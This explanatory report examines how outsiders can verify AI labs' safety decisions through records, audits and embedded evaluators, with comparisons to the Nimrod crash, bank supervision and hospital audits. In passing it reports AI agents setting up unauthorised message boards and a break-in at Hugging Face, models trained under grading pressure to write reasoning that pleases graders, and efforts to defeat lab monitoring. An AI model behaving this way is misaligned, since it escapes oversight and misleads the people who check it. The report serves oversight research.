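Anthropic has acknowledged that rushing made its tests worse. It is unclear how common time pressure is at other labs, or whether it affects what people write down.

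### Why the percentages do not carry over

These conditions are a reason to expect some gap at AI labs, but nobody can estimate its size from another field's figures. Even in one Copenhagen operating room, teams completed individual items in anywhere from 0% to 100% of operations. An average across such different tasks is a poor guide to any one of them, and a worse guide to a decision to release an AI model.

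The researchers could also observe many similar events. The FAA recommends observing at least 50 flights for each type of aircraft an airline flies, whereas a lab makes only a few major release decisions a year. If an observer found that the record misrepresented one of ten such decisions, the usual 95% confidence interval for the true rate of misrepresentation would run from less than 1% to about 45%. That interval assumes that the decisions were alike and independent. But they would concern different models and risks, and the same few people would make most of them, so one person's habits could affect every record.

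Most of these studies also had a fixed standard to compare the record with. For example, an engineer can measure the dust from a chimney again. A release decision can't be checked this way, because nobody can repeat it with the same people, knowing only what they knew at the time, and no instrument can measure whether safeguards "sufficiently minimize" a risk.

Some lab work, such as responding to automated alerts or running the tests that a framework requires, is repetitive enough to measure this way. An outsider could compare the lab's records for a random sample of these tasks with the original computer logs. That would give an error rate for routine work, but the lab might handle rare and difficult decisions quite differently.

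## What can a reviewer conclude from documents alone?

After a lab makes a release decision, an outside reviewer usually has only the documents that people wrote about it. Checking from these documents whether the lab followed its procedures is called record-based verification.

Suppose a lab's rules require a safety group to review a model's test results before release. A reviewer who reports that the lab followed this rule is making five claims: that a review document exists, that somebody wrote it at the stated time, that its content is accurate, that the right people considered it, and that it influenced the decision. Each claim is generally harder to establish than the one before.

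### Five claims in one

| Claim | Records that bear on it | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The document exists | The document itself, checked against a list of what the procedure requires | Someone may have written it after the release |
| Someone made it at the stated time | File history, automatic logs, emails with the document attached | The content may be false |
| Its content is accurate | Raw test output, the settings used, a repeat of the test | The right people may never have read it |
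| The right people considered it | Written comments, questions and the replies to them | They may already have made up their minds |
| It influenced the decision | Release plans from before and after the review, added conditions, delays | They might have decided the same without it |

Even a document's existence can be disputed. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*, reported a complaint by the watchdog group the Midas Project that OpenAI had not published risk assessments it had committed to, including for "loss of control" dangers. Even if the complaint is right, an outsider can't tell whether OpenAI never wrote the assessments or wrote them and didn't publish them.

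The date matters because an analysis finished after a release can't have informed the decision to release. File histories are better evidence of that date than the one on the cover. Some of the Australian nurses signed for a dose before giving it, so their records could misstate the order of events even when they recorded the medicine correctly.

A reviewer has to look at the raw results or repeat the test to check accuracy, because a complete record can be very wrong, as has happened with surgical checklists and pollution audits. Accurate results can also mislead by omission. OpenAI's test scores for the sycophantic GPT-4o update may all have been correct, but none of the tests measured sycophancy.

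A signature is weak evidence that somebody considered a document. Written criticism is stronger evidence, because it is hard to criticise the details of a report without reading it. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) concluded that the risk of Anthropic's models contributing to a catastrophe through misaligned actions was very low but not negligible. Anthropic published the report with two reviews, one by named members of its own staff and one by METR.

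The hardest thing for a reviewer to establish is that a document influenced a decision, because that depends on what would have happened without it. If a group reads a report and approves a release, the report may have persuaded them, or they may have decided weeks earlier, and the minutes could look the same. A reviewer can also underestimate a safety review's influence. Staff who expect tough questions may strengthen a model's safeguards beforehand, and the minutes will then show an easy approval even though the prospect of review changed a great deal.

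A reviewer can learn more from many decisions than from one by checking whether the lab delayed or restricted releases more often when test results were worrying. The safety committee of OpenAI's board formally requested two delays, which would be good evidence of its influence if the company then waited.

### What a completed form is worth

A routine document may tell a reviewer little. Suppose a reviewer is 70% confident, before seeing any paperwork, that a real safety review took place. Staff complete the lab's required form 98% of the time after a real review, but because it is easy to fill in, they also complete it 80% of the time when no real review happened. Finding a completed form should then raise the reviewer's confidence only to about 74%.

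Suppose there are 1,000 such cases. Staff held a real review in 700 of them and completed a form for 686 of those. They held no review in the other 300 but still completed 240 forms. Of the 926 forms, 686 followed a real review, so seeing a form should raise the reviewer's confidence that a real review took place from 70% to only about 74%.

If the form were hard to fake and appeared in only 10% of the 300 cases without a review, those cases would produce 30 forms. Then 686 of the 716 forms would follow a real review, and seeing one would raise the reviewer's confidence that a review took place to about 96%.

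The calculation is an application of Bayes' rule, which multiplies the odds that a review took place by a ratio:

new odds = old odds × (chance of the form after a review ÷ chance of the form without one)

That ratio is 9.8 for the hard form (98 ÷ 10) but about 1.2 for the easy one (98 ÷ 80), so a record is strong evidence when it is hard to produce without doing the work.

When a form is easy to complete, a missing form is more informative than a completed one. In the example, only 74 cases have no form, and a real review took place in 14 of them, so a missing form should lower the reviewer's confidence that a real review took place from 70% to about 19%. Checking for missing paperwork is therefore useful, even if complete paperwork proves little.

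Five easy forms would raise a reviewer's confidence to about 87% if people completed each one independently, but if one person ticks them all in a single sitting, they provide little more evidence than one form.

In a real lab nobody knows these percentages, so the reviewer has to judge how easily someone could have produced a record without doing the work. Raw test output with odd failures is hard to invent, and so is an exchange in which someone spots a specific mistake and the author fixes it. A record's length is a poor guide, especially now that a language model can write a hundred plausible pages in minutes.

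### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006 a British surveillance aircraft, RAF Nimrod XV230, caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in mid-air, and all 14 people on board died. Fuel had most likely overflowed during refuelling and touched a very hot pipe. The aircraft had a safety case, which was supposed to identify such dangers before they caused an accident.

Charles Haddon-Cave, the barrister who led the official inquiry, called the safety case for the Nimrod aircraft "a lamentable job from start to finish" in *The Nimrod Review* (2009). The manufacturer, BAE Systems, carried out the first two phases, a Ministry of Defence project team carried out the third, and the defence company QinetiQ was the independent adviser. Haddon-Cave found that they widely assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. The work became a paperwork exercise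 to confirm that assumption.

BAE Systems left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified". The hazard that probably destroyed the aircraft was in both groups. At handover meetings in 2004, the company gave the impression that the work was finished. QinetiQ signed it off without reading any of the reports, and the ministry's team later rated the fire risk as "Tolerable". Risktec's *The folly of ‘paper safety’* quotes the inquiry's verdict that the safety case was "virtually worthless as a safety tool".

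The manufacturer's reports showed how many hazards were unresolved, so an auditor who read them properly could have discovered much of the problem. Checking only for documents and signatures would not have revealed it, because there were plenty of both.

The Nimrod safety case documents alone would not have exposed all of the case's flaws. The Military Aviation Authority's *Manual of Air System Safety Cases (MASSC)* notes that the case never identified the danger from a valve that could expel fuel during refuelling. Experience with the aircraft had already shown that this fuel could run back along the fuselage and enter through joints further aft. To find that gap, a reviewer would have needed the fleet's incident records or a conversation with its maintainers. Very few of the staff at the Nimrods' base knew that the safety case existed, and it was fully accessible from only one computer,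 at a BAE Systems site.

In *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (2017), Haddon-Cave told engineers that safety case audits tended to examine process rather than substance. He quoted a former railway inspector's complaint that auditors would "chase paper trails" without checking what was happening on the ground. He wanted to rename safety cases "Risk Cases" so that writers would not start by assuming safety. He also wanted them to be shorter and written with front-line staff, but he still called them "invaluable" when used properly.

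The Nimrod is only one example, and critics of safety cases may rely on it too heavily. In *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper*, Wilkinson objected that one such critique gave the Nimrod far more space than researchers who had found benefits. But Wilkinson conceded that it is hard to prove a safety case prevented an accident. Sujan (2016) cites studies that found little evidence on how well safety cases work as a tool for regulators.

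### What AI safety cases could borrow

AI labs have begun to adopt safety cases. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) argue in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that the AI versions share the name but omit much of the method.

In industries such as aerospace and nuclear power, engineers are supposed to start the safety case when they start the design, and maintain it until they retire the system. They list the hazards, eliminate those they can and reduce the rest. They then record the remaining risk, and a named "risk owner" must decide whether to accept it. A hazard log tracks each hazard and the steps taken to address it.

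Work on AI safety cases has concentrated on arguing, at release, that a finished model does not behave dangerously. Feakins and colleagues contrast this with aircraft engines, which are safe because of decisions engineers made throughout development, not merely because nothing crashed during testing. They warn that a case written only at the end may become "paper safety", a document that confirms a decision already made.

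A hazard log would also help a reviewer check the claims about timing and influence. If staff keep one from the start, it can show when someone first raised a danger, who was responsible for it and what evidence staff used to close it. A reviewer could start by asking about any entry closed the day before launch without new evidence. A safety case written at release has no such history, and its author knows which conclusion the company needs.

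Feakins and colleagues also recommend the British principle of keeping risk "as low as reasonably practicable". The risk owner has to keep reducing a risk until the cost of going further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. A reviewer could then check which further safeguards a lab considered and why it rejected them, which is easier than judging whether its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" a risk.

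Feakins and colleagues expect many quantitative methods from other industries to work poorly for AI, and the field lacks the established standards that engineers elsewhere rely on. They also discuss an objection from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who thinks that safety cases have bad effects on how developers reason and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. They reply that a proper safety case is meant to collect evidence about risk throughout development. That is a fair description of the ideal, but the people who wrote the Nimrod safety case were supposed to be doing this too.

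### What document-led review of AI labs has achieved

In early 2026, METR ran a pilot review of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw written reasoning. Each also shared non-public information about what the models could do and how staff used and monitored AI inside the company. METR wrote a private report for each company and agreed with that company on what could be made public. It then published its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026).

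METR tested the models' capabilities itself, using six benchmarks and eight open-ended tasks, according to its *Progress Report* (2026). For other matters it relied partly on the companies, which described their monitoring systems and reported some incidents privately. The companies also said they had not deliberately trained their models' reasoning to look legible. That may well be true, but without the training records a reviewer can establish only that the companies said it.

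METR disclosed the limits of the arrangement. Companies could redact any non-public information about themselves, and METR mentioned a redaction only if it considered it highly relevant to its conclusions. In some cases METR left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. A company could also have withdrawn silently before approving the use of its information, so readers would not have known if a fifth had joined and left. But the companies had no right to approve the final report, which METR considered an improvement on earlier arrangements.

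The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) grades companies in six areas, including governance and accountability, and also surveys them. The survey answers are another form of work as disclosed, since they are what companies say about their own practices.

Labs have also reported their own lapses. The late and incomplete tests that Anthropic admitted in 2024 are clear examples of missed procedural steps. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) lists several more disclosures from the company's August report. In one instance, agents with unrestricted access to sensitive resources ran without monitoring. Anthropic had also exposed models' written reasoning to "grading pressure", which can teach a model to write reasoning that pleases the grader instead of revealing what the model is doing. The six incidents that Fried and Sabin reported at OpenAI were about how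 models behaved, so they reveal less about whether staff skipped a step.

A company's admission of a lapse is strong evidence that the lapse happened, because a company has little reason to confess to something it did not do. The admission is much weaker evidence of how many lapses there were, as is also true of hospital incident reports.

### What auditors would see

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that auditors state how much confidence their findings deserve, and describes four levels of assurance.

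| Level | Typical length | What auditors would see of the lab's decisions | What they could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limited | Weeks to a few months | Documents the lab provides and interviews with key staff | Gaps between documentation and practice |
| Moderate | Months | Release checklists, escalation logs, decision records and interviews across departments | Problems outside the sample, long-running concealment |
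| High | Several years | Major decisions as they happen, and internal messages about safety | Extremely sophisticated deception |
| Very high | Continuous | Everything, through several independent teams and unannounced inspections | Completely new methods of evasion |

Brundage and colleagues want at least limited assurance for all frontier AI, and moderate assurance soon for the leading companies. In January 2026 they thought limited audits were already possible, moderate ones could be ready by the middle of the year, and the two highest levels were not yet feasible. They very roughly estimated that a limited audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 and a moderate one $1 million or more.

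At the moderate level, auditors would repeat a sample of the lab's own tests and ask staff how they make decisions in practice. They might report, for example, that they "confirmed the release gate was followed for this deployment". That could establish that the right people considered the results, but probably not that the results influenced their decision. Auditors would have a better chance of judging influence at the high level, where they could watch a decision being made.

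Even auditors with extensive access can be misled if they look in the wrong place. Brundage and colleagues warn that it is easy to audit "what is most legible rather than what is most risk-relevant". A lab may have excellent paperwork for its main product and much less for a model that only its staff use. They also propose that auditors draw an unfavourable conclusion when a company refuses access without a good reason. Missing documents would then count against the lab, much as a missing form does in the invented example.

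Several contributors to the proposal work for organisations that evaluate AI models, including METR and Apollo Research, and could gain work from it. Still, some of its safeguards would restrict auditors as well as labs. At the high level, for instance, someone other than the audited company would have to fund the audit, a rule that the results from Gujarat support. Anthropic has taken a smaller step in this direction. It says that since April 2026 its Long-Term Benefit Trust has had the power to approve the company's choice of outside reviewers for its Risk Reports.

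Illinois will require audits from 2028. Their value will also depend on access, because an auditor who sees only the framework and finished reports cannot do much more than the limited level allows.

The EU's code of practice relies more on what companies write. A company that signs it normally has to send the EU's AI Office a report by the time it puts a covered model on the market. The report must justify the remaining risk and describe how the company decided to go ahead. It therefore directly addresses the claim about influence, but it is the company's own account, written for a regulator. Under the AI Act, the office can also request more documents and evaluate the model.

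### Why drafts and messages matter

The best reason not to give up on documents is the evidence that has come out in litigation, such as Mira Murati's screenshots about GPT-4 Turbo and General Motors' emails about replacement parts.

The formal file would not have been enough in either case. People wrote the revealing messages during the events, to get something done, and mostly without an outside reader in mind. They did not yet know the outcome, so they could not adjust their accounts to fit it.

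Memory is a poor substitute for documents. Witnesses forget or leave the lab, and they may sincerely come to believe a tidier version of what happened. A reviewer can correct their accounts using messages sent at the time, and can compare drafts to see which warning somebody removed and when.

A reviewer should ask for the material around a decision as well as the final report. However, the proposal from Brundage and colleagues would give auditors continuous access to internal messages about safety only at the high level, which is not yet feasible. More modestly, auditors could choose one or two past decisions themselves and read all the drafts and messages about them. The lab could not tidy those files in advance if it did not know which decisions the auditors would pick.

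Lawsuits may make this kind of evidence look better than it is. Courts can compel companies to hand it over, but most AI evaluators need the lab's consent. Some of the most useful messages may be privileged or never have been written. The parties also quote the messages that help them, which may not be typical. People usually sue when something has gone wrong, so court files cannot show how often the official record was right.

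## Can outside evaluators working inside a lab see how decisions are made?

Lawsuits can give outsiders the messages people wrote while making a decision, but usually years later and only after something has gone wrong. An embedded evaluator, an outside assessor who works inside a lab with some of employees' access, might see the decision as people make it. In September 2026 the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI both promised to let such evaluators in. So far, the resulting agreements have let outsiders examine AI models closely but have given them a much more limited view of the people who decide what to do with those models.

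### What being inside could add

A reviewer can see more than a lab's public documents without working inside the lab. For its 2025 review of Anthropic's first sabotage report, METR used internal materials, written answers to its questions and interviews with key employees. But Anthropic supplied all the documents, and the employees knew they were talking to an outsider.

An evaluator working inside the lab could also see material that nobody prepared for a reviewer. In a release meeting, they could hear whether anybody asks about a bad test result and whether people talk as if the launch date were already fixed. They could see from internal chat who does and doesn't hear about a problem, and from unfinished drafts which warnings somebody cut.

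Evaluators may find it most useful to observe how staff respond to a warning. The public still doesn't know how an OpenAI team reacted when it noticed agents exchanging messages in May 2026. An evaluator who could read that team's chat might have found out the same week.

Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, makes a similar case in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). It points out that many risks depend as much on the procedures and norms around a model as on the model itself. Outsiders who test a finished model shortly before release can't see whether the company monitors every use of the model or how staff react to an alarm.

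### Six days at OpenAI

METR and Redwood Research sent three people to OpenAI after the Hugging Face break-in. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), they spent six days there over three visits between 29 July and 16 August. They took no payment, but OpenAI gave them free use of its models to analyse the data, and METR valued that use at about $400,000.

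OpenAI set the dates the investigation would cover. OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions about the models, their instructions, what the agents did and whether the test had encouraged it. OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation and its planned fixes were out of scope. The investigators spoke in some depth with nine researchers, but they asked about the agents' behaviour and how OpenAI had assembled the data, not about who had decided to keep the test running.

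Working on site improved the evidence. OpenAI first provided about 285 transcripts of agents' work, which it had found by searching for signs of intrusion. The investigators wrote in their drafts that this set had gaps, and OpenAI invited them back twice and gave them a much broader set. They ended up with about 1,300 transcripts, which they estimated covered slightly more than 90% of what the agents did on the message board. They could request data but could not take it directly from OpenAI's systems.

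The outside evaluators arrived more than two weeks after the break-in ended, so they couldn't watch staff respond to it. But several researchers told them that the models had tended to set up unauthorised message boards since at least May. It would help to know when those researchers learned this, because colleagues restarted the tests in July without understanding why such a board mattered.

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published version of METR's report. The private version quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' raw reasoning, and OpenAI allowed 30 in the public one. METR said OpenAI made no undisclosed redactions that were important to the report's conclusions.

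### METR at Anthropic

In his September pledge, Dario Amodei described a broader role for embedded evaluators. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (SE Gyges, 2026) quotes him as saying they would "verify adherence to safety practices and commitments", report incidents and help assess how companies train their models. The first task is very close to checking whether a lab's practice matches its written procedures.

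Anthropic announced on 15 October that it had begun giving a METR team "employee-like access". EconoTimes reported in *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) that the team's six members had company equipment, a workspace and access to internal tools. Anthropic can require redactions but cannot veto what METR publishes (Boero, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, 2026). Anthropic wrote in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it wanted evaluators to understand its systems as well as it does. It also works with SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and the consultancy Accenture, but gives them less access and more limited rights to publish.

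If "employee-like" means what it appears to mean, METR's staff can read internal chat and drafts and ask colleagues what happened in a meeting. METR's first report with a high level of access, published on 5 November, is only a partial test of this, because it covered how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research, not how the company makes safety decisions, and most of the work came before the October announcement.

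According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, held about fifteen interviews, and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, although 1.3 or three times as fast would not have surprised them.

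METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative", so readers can't check it. Anthropic said the information could help other developers move faster, which is plausible for data on how a lab trains its models. METR was free to share its main conclusions about risk, and it listed which important evidence it could and could not discuss.

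Access to private material has already revealed one discrepancy. In the public version of its August risk report, Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it put its central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts how METR compared the two versions, calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. The public wording was not false, but it left out how close the estimate was to two and how unsure the company was. However, METR learned this by reading an unredacted report, which it could have done without working inside the lab.

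### OpenAI's November agreements

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised on 12 September that outside evaluators would get "employee-like access". *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which OpenAI published on 16 November, names four organisations and describes narrower access. Assessors would receive "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", including models at different stages of training, source code, data and monitoring systems. Each organisation's access depends on its assessment.

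Apollo Research is sending six people for four months. Its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) lists four subjects: whether training encourages models to subvert their developers' control, whether tests can provoke them to do so, whether they do so when staff use them, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind it.

METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards. METR can set its own priorities within that run. It has also provisionally agreed to test OpenAI's monitoring.

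Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models, will help OpenAI monitor and debug training. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though it will publish some of them. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) thought this looked much like contract work. He also cites a report that Goodfire turned down OpenAI's offer to buy it for more than $5 billion, which would suggest some independence.

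Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, has published the most detailed terms for this kind of access. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a pilot in which Transluce staff will spend six weeks, starting in early December, reviewing the tests OpenAI uses to detect deception and similar behaviour. They can see selected tests, many transcripts and safety case documents. They can ask for more, but OpenAI decides whether they get it. OpenAI also approves which Transluce staff take part.

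| Arrangement | People and time | Subject | Access to people and records | Limits on publishing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR and Redwood at OpenAI | Three people, six days | Agents' behaviour in the Hugging Face incident | Nine researchers, data on request | OpenAI could redact anything non-public |
| METR at Anthropic | Six people, from October | Safety practices, incidents and training; first report on research speed | Employee-like, with internal tools | Anthropic can require redactions but has no veto |
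| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people, four months | Whether models subvert control | Pre-approved staff, and others through OpenAI | OpenAI may request redactions, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |
| METR at OpenAI | Starts with one training run | Misbehaviour, then monitoring | Models and records from that run | OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | A team of interpretability researchers | Models' inner workings during training | Works with OpenAI's researchers | OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays |
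| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks from December | The quality of OpenAI's alignment tests | Selected tests, transcripts and safety case documents | No results on internal-only models; OpenAI may request redactions |

METR's policy is not to take payment for such assessments, and Transluce is taking none for its pilot, although both accept free computing. This avoids the problem in Gujarat, where factories paid their own auditors, but the lab can still choose its evaluators.

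The rule on conversations may matter more for studying decisions than any of the limits in the table. Apollo cannot publish information from discussions with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Such a rule is reasonable because one engineer's offhand remark may be wrong. But employees' accounts of how a decision was actually made are often hard to confirm independently, so OpenAI would in effect decide whether the public hears them. Apollo can disclose that OpenAI refused to confirm something and explain how that limits its conclusions.

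Critics told NPR that the scheme fell well short of Altman's promise (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four organisations really seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. If an employee who isn't on the approved list approaches Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before they discuss anything substantive. Von Arx also said that "Nobody has access to internal Slack", the messaging tool staff use to talk to one another.

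OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships. It said assessors can ask to speak to people not on the list. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the assessors were getting "deep access" to some of its researchers' most sensitive tools and models.

Ahmad may well be right about the tools and models, but OpenAI employees also have Slack and can talk to colleagues without asking permission. Transluce says its access is "not comparable" to that of an employee. The November pilot therefore doesn't meet Altman's pledge, although it may be a step towards it. OpenAI and Transluce intend to follow the pilot with broader access in early 2027.

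OpenAI linked its scheme to a different promise, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies agreed to work with independent outside auditors or evaluators. Mowshowitz thought the scheme plausibly satisfied the Accord and praised OpenAI for voluntarily choosing credible partners, but he worried that the company was quietly retreating from the stronger commitment.

The agreement with Transluce could influence decisions directly through the Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's board. The committee will receive the full, unredacted findings, and Transluce can take a disagreement straight to it. Its members are the people best placed to act, because they can demand reports and ask for delays, and they would see more than the public does.

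### Models studied more than people

The arrangements in the table cover seven projects so far, because METR has two at OpenAI under the November agreements. Four are mainly about how models behave or work internally: the Hugging Face investigation, Apollo's pilot, Goodfire's work and METR's study of the training run. The other three are about monitoring, the quality of OpenAI's tests and the speed of Anthropic's research. None is mainly about how people decide to release a model, stop a test or pass on a warning.

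METR's other work in 2026 follows a similar pattern. It lists eight further assessments of particular labs or models: four reviews of parts of Anthropic's risk reports, two attempts to defeat companies' monitoring systems, and two tests of models before release. The reviews come closest to studying decisions because they cover Anthropic's reasoning, but in them METR mostly assesses whether an argument is sound and rarely examines how Anthropic came to accept it.

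There are understandable reasons why outside evaluators study models rather than decisions. Most of them are experts in machine learning, and a model can be dangerous even if the lab's meetings went well. They can also repeat a test on a model, which they can't do with a decision. Labs are probably more comfortable with outsiders studying their software than studying their executives. Still, OpenAI's staff had several warnings before the break-in at Hugging Face, and a better test of the model would not have helped them much if nobody knew who had to act on the result.

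### What the proposals ask for

Three organisations published proposals in September, before most of the agreements existed.

GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* is the most practical of them. GovAI, a research nonprofit, covers seven design questions: scope, information gathering, duration, timing, terms of engagement, disclosure and escalation. It recommends that labs begin now with at least three areas: monitoring of AI agents inside the company, those agents' security controls and permissions, and model alignment. It wants assessments to be continuous, with detailed reports at least every three months and a clear route for raising serious concerns. It also argues that labs can give outsiders deeper access under stronger security when the outsiders work on site.

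The AI Evaluator Forum, which sets standards for outside evaluators, wants them to have stronger rights. Its *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) was signed by more than a hundred people, including the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton. It calls for evaluators to have access equivalent to that of the lab's own "highly privileged employees", with private conversations with staff and unfiltered contact with the board. Labs could redact findings only temporarily and only to protect a short list of interests, such as security and customers' privacy. Evaluators would also be protected against retaliation, including lawsuits and the loss of funding.

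Apollo Research also wants access like an employee's, but its proposed assessments would follow a model through its later training and examine "the process by which the developer responded to warning signs". Apollo Research also insists on "meta-transparency", the right to tell readers what limits it worked under.

These proposals overlap considerably, and at least two of the GovAI paper's co-authors signed the forum's letter, but they differ over what to accept in the meantime. GovAI treats its recommendations as a starting point, while the forum presents its conditions as the minimum for a credible evaluation. Transluce's chief executive signed the letter in September. Two months later, Transluce accepted terms that fall short of it and openly explained how. That seems reasonable for a first pilot, but if labs come to treat such terms as normal, the forum's minimum conditions will have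 much less influence.

The proposals also differ in how much of human decision-making they cover. Apollo explicitly includes how a developer responds to warnings. The forum includes companies' oversight and operational practices, and wants evaluators to examine serious incidents. GovAI says that risk depends on how companies govern their models internally, but a lab could cover the three areas GovAI recommends without letting outside evaluators into the meeting where executives approve a release.

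### What bank examiners saw and missed

Amodei cited a precedent in banking when he made his pledge, and Anthropic has compared METR's staff to resident bank examiners. Examiners from the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) work year-round in the offices of the largest American banks.

These examiners have much more power than METR. The law lets them inspect all of a bank's affairs, the bank cannot remove them, and their agencies can order the bank to make changes. But they normally keep their findings confidential, while METR can publish. Because METR relies on publicity rather than legal force, losing most of its evidence to redaction hurts it more than it would hurt an examiner.

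There is good evidence that bank supervision affects how much risk banks take. The economists John Kandrac and Bernd Schlusche studied what happened after 1983, when the office supervising savings institutions in one American region moved from Little Rock to Dallas and most of its supervisory staff left. The number of examinations fell sharply. Institutions in that region took more risks than similar ones elsewhere, and more of them failed. The study looked at examinations in general, so it doesn't show how much examiners add by working inside a bank.

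On-site examiners didn't help much in 2012, when JPMorgan Chase lost more than $6 billion on trades that its Chief Investment Office had made in London. Roughly a hundred examiners from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) and the New York Fed worked at the bank, but press reports said none was stationed in that office. A Federal Reserve team had earlier recommended a full examination of the unit, but the New York Fed never carried it out. A Senate inquiry found that the bank had given the OCC incomplete information about the unit's trading.

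AI labs may have a similar problem. Six people at Anthropic can't follow every team, and METR will probably go where it expects the greatest risk. At OpenAI, the November agreements specify which training run or tests the evaluators will study. If the next serious mistake happens elsewhere in the company, the evaluators may be as badly placed to see it as the examiners in New York were to see the trades in London.

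Examiners can also see a problem clearly and fail to get it fixed. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023, it had 31 open warnings from its supervisors, about three times as many as similar banks. A Federal Reserve review concluded that supervisors had not done enough to make the bank fix its problems quickly. Those supervisors had legal powers, whereas an evaluator at a lab who finds that staff ignore warnings can only tell the company, its board or the public.

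### People who know they are being watched

In a 2014 study by Jocelyn Srigley and colleagues, sensors on soap dispensers in a Toronto hospital recorded about three times as much use when a hygiene auditor was in sight. Airlines also worry that observers in the cockpit change how crews behave. Staff at a lab might likewise ask harder questions in a meeting that METR attends.

Being observed changes people's behaviour less over months than over days, because they get tired of performing and have work to do. This is a reason to prefer GovAI's continuous assessments to short visits. Better behaviour under observation still has some value, since patients benefit when hospital staff wash their hands, even if they do it only because someone is watching. But a reader who assumed the observed meetings were typical of the rest would be misled.

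Staff can also move conversations to places an evaluator can't see. Banks must keep their staff's business messages, partly so that regulators can inspect them. Since 2021, American regulators have fined financial firms more than $2 billion because employees, including senior managers, discussed business on WhatsApp and other unapproved channels. Many of them probably did it for convenience, not to hide anything, but the record was still incomplete. An evaluator who can read a lab's Slack would also miss conversations held elsewhere, and staff who knew that outsiders were reading it would have one more reason to talk in person.

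Tomek Korbak says OpenAI dismissed him over how he had communicated with METR. OpenAI has not confirmed his account, but colleagues who have read it may prefer to tell the next evaluator as little as possible.

### Sharing the company's outlook

After the financial crisis, the New York Fed asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia, to find out why its supervisors had missed so much. He interviewed about two dozen people there and described a culture in which examiners deferred to the banks and hesitated to speak up. One of them told him, "Within three weeks on the job, I saw the capture set in." Capture means that regulators come to serve or think like the industry they oversee.

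Carmen Segarra, whom the New York Fed hired in 2011 to examine Goldman Sachs, later described a meeting in which a Goldman employee said that certain consumer laws did not apply to clients who were wealthy enough. When Segarra expressed surprise afterwards, another regulator replied, "You didn't hear that." The Fed dismissed Segarra after seven months. It denied that her findings were the reason, and a judge threw out her lawsuit on legal grounds without deciding whether her account was true. If it is, both outsiders heard the remark, but only Segarra thought it should be recorded.

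This kind of capture can happen without bribery. People who work beside a bank's staff learn why each decision made sense to the staff. A good evaluator needs that understanding, but it also makes the decisions easier to excuse. At NASA, the engineers who understood the O-rings best had gradually come to accept damage to them.

SE Gyges, who writes a newsletter on AI, argues that METR is already too close to Anthropic to check it. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some lab staff. An accountant with similar ties might have to withdraw from an audit. But METR has published unwelcome findings about both companies, and it doesn't depend on their money. METR says that by August it had raised around $71 million in commitments in six months.

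Banking regulators try to limit capture by rotating examiners between banks, and a senior examiner who leaves must wait a year before working for a bank they examined. OpenAI's protocols also include disclosures of conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods. The AI Evaluator Forum recommends sending evaluators from several organisations, which also helps, especially if they publish where they disagree. But few people can do this work, and many of them know one another.

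### An invitation can end

Even a bank can limit what its examiners see. For a time in 2011, JPMorgan stopped sending its regulator, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), its investment bank's daily profit-and-loss reports. The Senate inquiry reported that JPMorgan's chief executive ordered this because he thought the OCC was getting too much information. The OCC could insist that the bank resume the reports. An AI lab has more freedom to limit access, because outside evaluators work there under agreements that it can decline to renew.

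In a footnote to its report on the Hugging Face incident, METR wrote that it relies on good relationships with companies and knew that a harsh report might discourage labs from inviting investigators in the future. It said these considerations "impacted judgment calls" during drafting, editing and redaction, but that it stood by its substantive conclusions.

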